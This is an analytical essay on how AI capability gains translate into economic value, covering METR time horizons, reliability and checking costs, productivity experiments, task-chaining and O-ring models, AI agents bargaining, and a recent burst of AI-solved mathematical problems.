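### Does an AI system have a half-life?

If each minute's worth of human work carries the same risk of failure, the time horizon is a half-life, like a radioactive atom's. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this model fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the failure rate per minute halves over the same period.

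The model also predicts that the task length at which a system succeeds 80 per cent of the time should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, times its 50 per cent horizon. METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considers within the margin of error. A system with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 3.9 hours, a 99 per cent horizon of 10 minutes and a 99.9 per cent horizon of one minute. If horizons double every 131 days, the 99 per cent horizon would reach 12 hours a little over two years after the 50 per cent horizon did. Users who need high reliability therefore reach their apparent threshold much later than those who can tolerate failure.

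People do not seem to fit the model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The model would then predict about 6 per cent success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the figure might combine results from people of different ability.

By 2026 Ord had changed his view and concluded that AI agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao shows that the data cannot establish this either, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks carry a constant failure risk of 1 per cent per minute and the other half 10 per cent, the average success rate is 63 per cent on ten-minute tasks and 47 per cent on twenty-minute ones. If every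 task had the same constant risk, the twenty-minute rate would be only 39 per cent (63 per cent squared). The risk therefore seems to fall with time even though it is constant in every task.

There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. According to Zhao, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that in 83 per cent of all sets of repeated attempts, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if attempts were independent. A 50 per cent horizon therefore describes a mixture of tasks the system can do and tasks it cannot, and trying again often does not help.

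This mixture makes the effect of reliability gains on long tasks look less like a threshold. Suppose a system's horizon rises from one hour to ten. With a constant failure rate, its chance of finishing an eight-hour task rises from 0.4 per cent to 57 per cent. With METR's curve at *β* = 1, which roughly matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rises from 11 per cent to 56 per cent. The improvement is still large, but it no longer starts from near zero.

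Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, the ones that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause. So *p* can fall as *n* grows, and a tenfold reduction in errors on short tasks may not make the feasible task ten times longer.

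### Where the task suite runs out

METR's estimates became much less precise in 2026 because the best models could do most of its tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that prediction much too conservative. The 1.1 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In February METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

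On 20 November 2026, METR published a new suite of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The update also added tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

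The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some tenfold gains in horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

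The fitted curve can mislead as well. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four. The curve had to pass between these results, and it put the horizon at 59 minutes.

Horizons on companies' own work appear to be far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This is a reason not to read METR's figures as the length of any job a model can do, though an 80 per cent horizon is a fragile measure. If a system fails on a quarter of requests for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing background information, it has no 80 per cent horizon, even if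 it handles the other requests perfectly.

### Why an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited ability

Conversely, a system that succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks at every length fails two times in five, yet its horizon is infinite because its success rate never falls to 50 per cent. An infinite horizon means only that, on one kind of task, the success rate does not fall below the chosen level as tasks get longer.

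Some analysts instead define the horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate falls to the human rate. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* refers in its title to the enormous values this definition can produce when the model's success rate falls only slightly faster with task length than the human rate does. Suppose that on one-minute tasks a model's odds of success are eight times a person's, and that this advantage halves with every tenfold increase in length. The odds are equal after three such increases, at 1,000 minutes. If a second model starts with the same advantage but it shrinks by a factor of only 1.19 each time, the odds are equal after about 12 increases, at a trillion minutes, or nearly two million years. The second model's horizon is a billion times longer, but its odds of success on a 1,000-minute task are less than five times the first's.

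An infinite horizon would also describe performance only on the kinds of tasks used to measure it. A problem that no person has solved has no human completion time, so it can't be given a measured place on the scale. A system might carry out every known procedure without error and still be unable to find a new proof or choose a promising line of research.

### Mistakes that can be repaired

A system's horizon can also grow because it gets better at correcting its mistakes. Suppose it errs on 1 per cent of its steps but immediately corrects 90 per cent of those errors. Then 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting mistake, and the horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. Correcting 99 per cent raises it to about 6,900. If the system corrected every error, its horizon would be infinite even though it still erred on 1 per cent of steps. In practice a system may miss the same kind of error every time,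 and Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to check their answers did not completely stop earlier mistakes from causing new ones.

How much harm a mistake does depends on the task. A system that makes an error on 1 per cent of steps will make ten mistakes on average over 1,000 steps. If it notices every mistake and each takes two extra steps to fix, the task takes 2 per cent longer. If any mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000. Programming is close to the first case when the programmer can run tests and restore an earlier version. Sending irreversible payments is close to the second. The same gain in reliability saves the programmer a little time but can determine whether the person sending payments succeeds at all.

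### When checking costs less than doing the work

For most users the practical question is whether it is cheaper to use the system and check its work than to do the work themselves. Let *H* be the cost of doing a task by hand, *A* the cost of an AI attempt, *C* the cost of checking it, *R* the cost of putting a failed attempt right and *q* the chance that the attempt is good. Using the system saves money when

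*A* + *C* + (1 − *q*)*R* < *H*.

Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $50 an hour, so *H* is $100. An AI attempt costs $2 and a reliable check costs $38. If the person must redo failed work from the beginning, *R* is also $100, and the system pays for itself once *q* exceeds 40 per cent. If the person can repair a failed draft for $80, the break-even point falls to 25 per cent. Cheaper checking also lowers the break-even point, even if the system has not improved.

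At some point, checking the work costs more than it saves. Suppose again that failed work must be redone and that each uncaught error costs $1,000.

| Chance that the AI's work is right | Average cost with a check | Average cost without a check | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $110 | $702 | Do it by hand ($100) |
| 60% | $80 | $402 | AI with a check |
| 90% | $50 | $102 | AI with a check |
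| 95% | $45 | $52 | AI with a check |
| 99% | $41 | $12 | AI without a check |
| 99.9% | $40 | $3 | AI without a check |

The cost of the cheapest choice begins to fall at 40 per cent and falls more steeply, but without a jump, above 95.8 per cent, the point at which checking and not checking cost the same. Human work drops suddenly at that point, from about 51 minutes per task of checking and redoing to none, apart from dealing with the consequences of missed errors. An employer would notice little change in average cost as the threshold was crossed, but the person who did the checking might lose their job.

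The second crossing point depends heavily on what a missed error costs. If a missed error costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, the check remains worthwhile until the system is right about 99.96 per cent of the time. A company with many kinds of work would therefore drop its checks one by one as models improved, starting where mistakes cost least, so its total hours of checking could still decline smoothly.

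## Do better models bring proportionally better results in everyday work?

Most studies of AI and productivity compare people with and without an AI system, so they cannot show how much a slightly better system adds. To measure that, researchers have to keep the people and the work the same and change only the model. Technical progress does not guarantee value to users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved about as much as the usual scaling trends implied.

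### Translators, consultants and managers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports one of the first experiments to vary the model. In it, 300 professional translators each translated six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They did the first without help and the others with one of 13 language models or with none, and three experienced translators graded the results. For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, the translators finished 12.3 per cent sooner, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and their earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, rose by 16.1 per cent.

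These gains follow a straight line with no visible step when plotted against the logarithm of compute. They are far from proportional to compute, since a gain of 16.1 per cent for a tenfold increase means an elasticity of about 0.06. Translators who had been slower than the median on the first text saved 21.1 per cent of their time per tenfold increase in compute, while the faster ones saved only 4.9 per cent.

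Merali (2025) repeated the exercise with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report and analysing the results of a trial. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8 per cent. A tenfold increase in compute alone cut it by an estimated 6 per cent, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The yearly reduction was 10.7 per cent on analysis and writing tasks. It was 4.8 per cent on tasks that required other software, such as spreadsheets and email, and again the true effect could be zero. However, the participants had only a text chatbot, and models that can operate software themselves might have done better on these tasks.

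If the time per task falls by 8 per cent a year, it halves in a little over eight years. METR's time horizon has grown nearly sevenfold a year since 2023, so each 1 per cent gain in time horizon corresponded to roughly a 0.04 per cent gain in working speed. The comparison is crude, because the tasks and models differ. The 8 per cent may also be too high, since Merali treated workers without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, and part of the effect could come from having any model at all.

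On the analytical tasks, people with AI averaged about 4.3 on a seven-point quality scale whichever model they had, compared with 3.5 for people without AI. When the models did the tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged more than 6. People improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse, so the elasticity of quality with respect to compute was about zero for people working with AI. An employer who sent out the strongest models' drafts unedited would have raised the average grade from 4.3 to about 6 without any change in the model.

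### A rising tide of usable answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI overtakes workers abruptly or gradually. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at one narrow group of tasks, then another. In a rising tide, their success rate improves on most tasks at once.

The MIT FutureTech team took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-5 to write realistic examples of them. They collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People who had worked in the occupation for at least six months then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without editing it.

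Of the 60,845 ratings, 60 per cent reached that level, and 27 per cent put the answer above the standard of an average worker. The success rate fell only slowly with task length, from about 60 to 53 per cent when a task took people ten times as long. The slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data would have meant a drop to 34 per cent.

Progress over time was also gradual. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

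Mertens and colleagues assume that the odds of success grow by a constant factor each year, so the success rate follows a shallow S-curve. Their figures for 90-minute tasks imply a factor of about 1.4. At that rate, success would rise from 70 per cent to 77, 82, 87 and 90 per cent in successive years, levelling off as a chess program's share of wins does. They project success rates of 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, depending on task length, but treat this as an upper bound because it assumes that AI progress will not slow down.

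The same data can suggest very rapid progress when measured by task length. At a fixed success rate, the length of task that models could complete doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's time horizon has doubled. But success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in success rate produces a large increase in time horizon. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

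The researchers could not fully explain why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. Removing METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, and errors in the reported task times could explain the difference only if they were implausibly large, typically more than fivefold. They suspect the curves differ because METR's software and research problems usually have a definite solution, whereas many office tasks have a range of acceptable ones. The design of their study may also contribute. Every example contained all the information it required, and models had to answer in at most 700 words of text. The study therefore left out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues, where an early mistake has more chances to spoil later steps.

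### Paid projects and merged code

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests longer jobs of this kind, using 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. An AI agent attempts each whole project, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's.

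When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects. About eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5 on 16.1 per cent. The top score had grown more than sixfold while the failure rate had fallen only from 97.5 to 83.9 per cent, as happens on the lower part of an S-curve. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, part of the gain came from better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out a plan.

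A natural experiment in programming found no clear gain from using a better model. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of them on GitHub, where programmers propose changes to a project as "pull requests" and someone then merges or rejects them. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

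When the developers had access to Fable 5, the share of their requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also examined five upgrades from one Claude model to the next, covering 1,208 developers, and found a change of −0.9 points in that share (−1.9 to +0.2). Developers who upgraded had 2.4 per cent more requests merged per week than those who did not, but the interval ran from −4.9 to +10.2 per cent.

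These figures are weaker evidence about the models than they seem, because the merge rate could hardly rise. Developers already got 94.5 per cent of their requests merged before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019 requests, developers had merged 95 per cent of their own, usually without anyone else's approval. The number merged per week has no upper limit, but a small correction counts the same as a major new feature, and the interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile gain. Hua's results are still evidence against a large jump in finished requests from one model to the next.

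### Why a whole job speeds up less than its parts

Even a model that does its share of a job very quickly leaves the rest of the job as slow as before. Suppose a job takes one hour by hand, and AI does a share *a* of it *s* times faster. The human part now takes 1 − *a* hours and the AI part *a*/*s* hours, so

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*).

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

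| Share done by AI | AI 2 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

The elasticity of the speed-up with respect to *s* equals the share of the job's current time taken by the AI part. When AI does 90 per cent of the work, that share starts at 90 per cent, then falls to 47 per cent once the AI is ten times faster and 8 per cent once it is a hundred times faster. The effect of making the AI faster is therefore almost proportional at first, but shrinks towards zero as the AI keeps improving.

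Automating more of the job has the opposite pattern. With unlimited speed the formula becomes 1/(1 − *a*), which also gives the total number of units in a chain reaction that dies out. Going from 90 to 91 per cent automation raises the speed-up from 10 to about 11, while going from 98 to 99 per cent raises it from 50 to 100. At any finite speed the curve is gentler, and it reaches *s* at full automation. The speed-up rises slowly over most of the range and steeply near the end, with no sudden jump.

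A better model usually raises both *a* and *s*, so its effect on a job depends on which of the two was limiting it. The slow gains in Merali's study would make sense if participants spent most of their time reading the instructions, judging the draft and rewriting it, because a faster or cleverer chatbot doesn't shorten those steps much.

### O-rings and weak links

The formula for partial automation counts only time. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considered quality, in production where a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. His title refers to the rubber seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Kremer defines a worker's skill at a task, *q*, as the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. With *n* tasks, expected output is

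*y* = *k*^*α* × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*,

where *k* is capital, *α* is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, and *B* is output per worker, with one unit of capital, if everyone does everything perfectly.

If a product takes ten tasks, raising every *q* from 0.95 to 0.99 raises its average value from 60 to 90 per cent of the maximum. The arithmetic is the same as for ten-token answers. Kremer uses this effect to explain how small differences in skill could produce large differences in income between countries.

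In this model a firm cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones, and a good worker is worth most among other good workers. Suppose AI raises the quality of one task from 0.9 to 1. If the other nine tasks each have a quality of 0.99, the product gains 9 per cent of its full value, but if they each have a quality of 0.8, it gains only 1.3 per cent. The same AI model can therefore be worth about seven times as much to one firm as to another.

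Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a related idea to quantities. In their model, output *Y* depends on the amounts *Y*ᵢ of many different tasks:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones, the "weak links", limit the total. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. With two equally important tasks and *σ* = 0.3, doubling the amount of one raises output by 25 per cent, and an unlimited amount of it raises output by only 35 per cent. In Kremer's model, by contrast, raising the quality of any task by 1 per cent always adds 1 per cent to output until the task is perfect.

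Computers seem to have brought less than proportional gains. Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, as one would expect if computing had become plentiful while other inputs stayed scarce.

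Amdahl's law is the extreme case in which *σ* is zero and tasks cannot replace one another. If *σ* is higher and workers move to the tasks that remain, the limit on the gain from infinitely fast AI becomes (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1−*σ*)), assuming that all tasks are alike. For *a* = 0.9 and *σ* = 0.3, the limit is 27 times instead of 10. Tadepalli uses the same limit for AI research.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, output doesn't jump when a firm automates a task. The firm switches from a worker to a machine when their costs become equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the sectors Jones and Tonetti studied. They estimate that without any new automation after 1950, US businesses would have missed 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. The figure is uncertain, partly because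 they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to establish which tasks firms had automated and when.

If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth in their model reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review, makes the same point about timing. Full automation multiplies output by 100 in all the scenarios it compares, but most of that growth comes later when tasks are harder to substitute for one another.

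Researchers disagree about how serious the weak links are, and Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this dispute. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, show how much the results depend on what is assumed about weak links. In a model with an elasticity of substitution of 1, which rules out such bottlenecks, automating just 13 per cent of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. They agree that bottlenecks matter, but argue that fast enough automation could overcome them.

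### How many thresholds make a smooth curve

Each of a firm's tasks can have a threshold while the total number AI can do rises smoothly. Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks and hands each one to AI when capability reaches the level that task requires. If those levels follow a bell curve centred on 100, the number of tasks handed over when a new model raises capability from 99 to 101 depends on how widely the levels are spread.

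| Standard deviation of the levels | Tasks handed over at 99 | Tasks handed over at 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 480 | 520 |
| 5 | 421 | 579 |
| 1 | 159 | 841 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the top row, 40 tasks pass their thresholds and the firm makes a small, steady gain, while in the bottom row the same model improvement transforms the firm.

Average success can therefore rise gradually while success on individual tasks changes abruptly. In the model that Mertens and colleagues use to interpret their curve, the curve is flat either because longer tasks do not have many more dependent steps, or because the number of steps an AI system gets through before a fatal mistake varies widely. Their data also cannot show whether a system has a 60 per cent chance on every task or always succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks and never on the rest. METR's repeated attempts suggest that, in software at least, the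 second description is closer to the truth.

The averaging fails when many tasks have similar difficulty. A call centre may answer thousands of nearly identical questions a day, so one new model can take over most of them at once. This would barely affect the wider economy, but the change would be sudden and large for someone whose whole job is to answer those questions. Many different tasks can also depend on one missing ability. If models could write reports, analyse data and plan schedules but could not open the necessary files, learning to open them would make all three kinds of work possible at once.

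### When one step gates the rest

Averaging also fails within a job whose steps depend on one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) combines Kremer's assumption that the qualities of tasks multiply with a worker who has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which changes the value of automating them. A firm may therefore do best to automate several tasks together, even when machines improve smoothly.

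Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, reach a similar result by looking at the order of the steps. In their model, a firm can let AI do several consecutive steps as a chain, with a person checking only the final output. For example, AI might fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and a data scientist would check only the report. A step in the middle that AI does badly breaks the chain and requires an extra check.

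Suppose a firm has a job with three steps, each costing $40 by hand. A check costs $20, AI attempts cost nothing, and the AI tries again whenever its work fails the check. It always gets the first and last steps right, but gets the middle one right with probability *r*. If a person does the middle step, the firm pays $40 for that step and $40 for two checks, or $80 in all. If the AI does all three steps, the firm needs 1/*r* checks on average, which cost $20/*r*.

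While *r* is below 25 per cent, improvements in the AI's work on the middle step save nothing. Above that point the firm hands the whole job to the AI, and its cost falls to $67 at 30 per cent, $40 at 50 per cent and $20 at 100 per cent. At 30 per cent, the middle step on its own would still be cheaper by hand ($40 against $67), but giving it to the AI avoids breaking the chain of AI steps. The division of labour changes abruptly at 25 per cent, when the person stops doing any of the steps and only checks the result, but the cost does not jump.

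Demirer and colleagues tested this mechanism by combining O\*NET tasks with data on how people use Anthropic's models. The steps that AI performs tend to be consecutive. Among similar steps in different jobs, AI is more likely to perform those whose neighbouring steps it also performs. AI performs fewer of the steps suited to it when they are scattered through a job. The data support the idea that steps depend on their neighbours, but they do not follow firms over time, so they cannot show whether firms reorganise suddenly when a model passes a certain quality.

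## When does a slightly better system succeed where others fail?

Averaging smooths a firm's results because every finished task adds to the total. But in a contest such as a lawsuit or a patent race, the loser can do nearly as well as the winner and still receive nothing, so a small difference in capability can decide the outcome.

### Long matches and close races

If player A beats player B in 55 per cent of single games, A wins the majority of games in a 101-game match about 84 per cent of the time.

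| A's chance in one game | Best of 11 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | practically 100% |

Longer matches favour the better player because skill adds up faster than luck. With a 55 per cent chance of winning each game, A can expect to win about 10 more games than B out of 101, and luck typically shifts that difference by about 10 in either direction. Over 1,001 games, the expected lead is about 100 and the typical shift is only about 32. As A's chance of winning each game rises, A's chance of winning the match follows a steep S-curve with no sudden jump. This curve is still much gentler than the one for a 101-step task in which every step must go right, because A can lose 50 of the 101 games and still win the match.

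This kind of threshold has no fixed place on a scale of capability, because the steep part of the curve lies where the players are equal and moves whenever the opponent improves. A 55 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. If both players gain 100 points, their chances stay the same. If only B does, A goes from winning 84 per cent of the long matches to winning about 3 per cent, despite playing as well as before.

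A small lead also matters less when luck has more influence on the result. Suppose two systems race to find the same fault in a program, and each has a small, constant chance of finding it in any given minute. If one system's chance is 10 per cent higher, it finds the fault first in only about 52 per cent of races. If search times never varied, the faster system would win every race, even if it were only 1 per cent faster.

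### Markets that one seller can serve

A market can magnify small differences even without a rule that only one competitor may win. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains how this happens when customers won't accept more mediocre work in place of good work, like the diners in Kremer's chef example, and technology lets one seller serve many customers at little extra cost. An excellent surgeon can charge more than a good one but can operate on only so many patients, whereas an excellent singer can sell recordings worldwide.

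A seller's income is the price multiplied by the number of customers, and in Rosen's model both rise with talent. If 1 per cent more talent allowed a singer to charge 2 per cent more and sell 10 per cent more recordings, the singer's income would rise by about 12 per cent, an elasticity of about 12. Income would still rise smoothly with talent rather than jump at a threshold.

Sales have a true threshold if all customers agree on which product is better and the seller has unlimited capacity. Suppose two AI services each cost $10 a month per customer to run, and a million customers would pay 20 cents a month more for the better one. The weaker firm can cut its price to $10, but the better firm can then charge just under $10.20 and win every customer. The better firm goes from no customers to a million as soon as it takes the lead, but its profit grows in proportion to the size of that lead.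 It earns at most 20 cents per customer, or $200,000 a month, and would earn at most half that if customers would pay only 10 cents more for its service.

AI fits Rosen's conditions fairly well, since a company can run many copies of its best model. But each copy needs computing power, and customers differ in what they need and can afford, so weaker and cheaper models can keep part of the market.

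### When AI agents bargain with each other

The two sides in a negotiation usually share the gain, so a weaker negotiator may lose only part of it. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine language models bargain over real products, including cars, houses and electronic devices. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each buyer had one of five budgets, and the talks could last up to 30 rounds.

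To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, they compared prices in the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under all seven pairings of models. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. Weak buyers paid a strong seller about 1 to 2 per cent more than a strong buyer did, while weak sellers received about 7 to 14 per cent less from a strong buyer than a strong seller did.

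A seller can lose a larger share of profit than those percentages suggest, because profit is only the part of the price above cost. If a product costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a price cut of 14 per cent removes 70 per cent of the profit. Over the whole experiment, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much profit as GPT-3.5, which closed many deals but at thin margins. Among six Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better deals in both roles.

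Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) repeated the comparison with real belongings. Claude agents traded for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

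People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku, and the average person took part in five or six. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or 12 to 13 per cent of the average price of $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them, and of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Two models are too few to show how results change as capability increases, but the experiment shows that people with the weaker model may not notice a sizeable disadvantage.

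Liang and Xu (2026) found an effect closer to a threshold, though in mistakes rather than prices. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew the likely demand. Models in the weakest of three tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent in the middle tier and zero in the strongest. Efficiency rose only from 91.0 per cent in the weakest tier to 98.9 per cent in the strongest. A firm that upgrades from the weakest tier to the middle one may therefore gain little on a typical contract but no longer need to check each one for losses.

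Greater capability did not guarantee a larger share. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gain when it sold to other companies' strongest models, whereas Google's Gemini kept 48 per cent. A general score may not measure the skill that a particular contest rewards. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found a similar gap between abilities in a different bargaining experiment, where AI agents could mostly tell what the other side wanted but did not use that knowledge to plan their offers.

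### Problems that are either solved or not

A proof with one gap that nobody can fill does not settle a conjecture. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were settled in six months during the recent wave of AI results. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four.

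For comparison, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found a half-life of about 100 years for conjectures listed on Wikipedia. At that rate, 100 open problems would produce about one solution every year and a half. The estimate is rough because people remember some conjectures better than others, but no plausible correction would bring it close to 32 solutions in six months.

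Steady progress can still produce such a burst if many problems, like the tasks of some firms, are close together in difficulty. If the difficulties of 100 problems follow a bell curve and a system's capability rises by one standard deviation every six months, it will solve about 2, 14, 34, 34, 14 and 2 of them in successive six-month periods. If the difficulties were spread four times as widely, it would solve no more than 10 in any six-month period.

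One reason to expect this kind of bunching is that mathematicians have already solved most of the problems that people can solve with reasonable effort, so the famous problems still open start at roughly the limit of human ability. A steadily improving system solves none of them until it approaches that limit, and then becomes able to solve many at about the same time. The argument is weaker for problems that are still open because mathematicians neglected them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that nobody had directly tackled many open problems for years.

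More attempts could explain part of the burst. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The papers fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of a further 27 per cent. The model produced a result worth publishing on about one problem in eleven, so it would have produced far fewer results if OpenAI had tried it on only a hundred problems. But if the number of attempts explained all of the burst, older models should have had a similar success rate per attempt, and the new solutions should mostly be to neglected problems. About 90 of them were to problems on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important, many of which experts had worked on for decades.

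Heavier use of computing power on each problem does not seem to explain the results, because each solution was fairly cheap. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a service the public can buy. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the true figure is about eleven times higher, which is still cheap for mathematics of this kind. Failed attempts also complicate the cost of OpenAI's earlier release of ten proofs, since Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had given a figure of under $2,000 each without disclosing how many other problems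 it had tried. Computing power did still matter, because training a more capable model takes a great deal of it.

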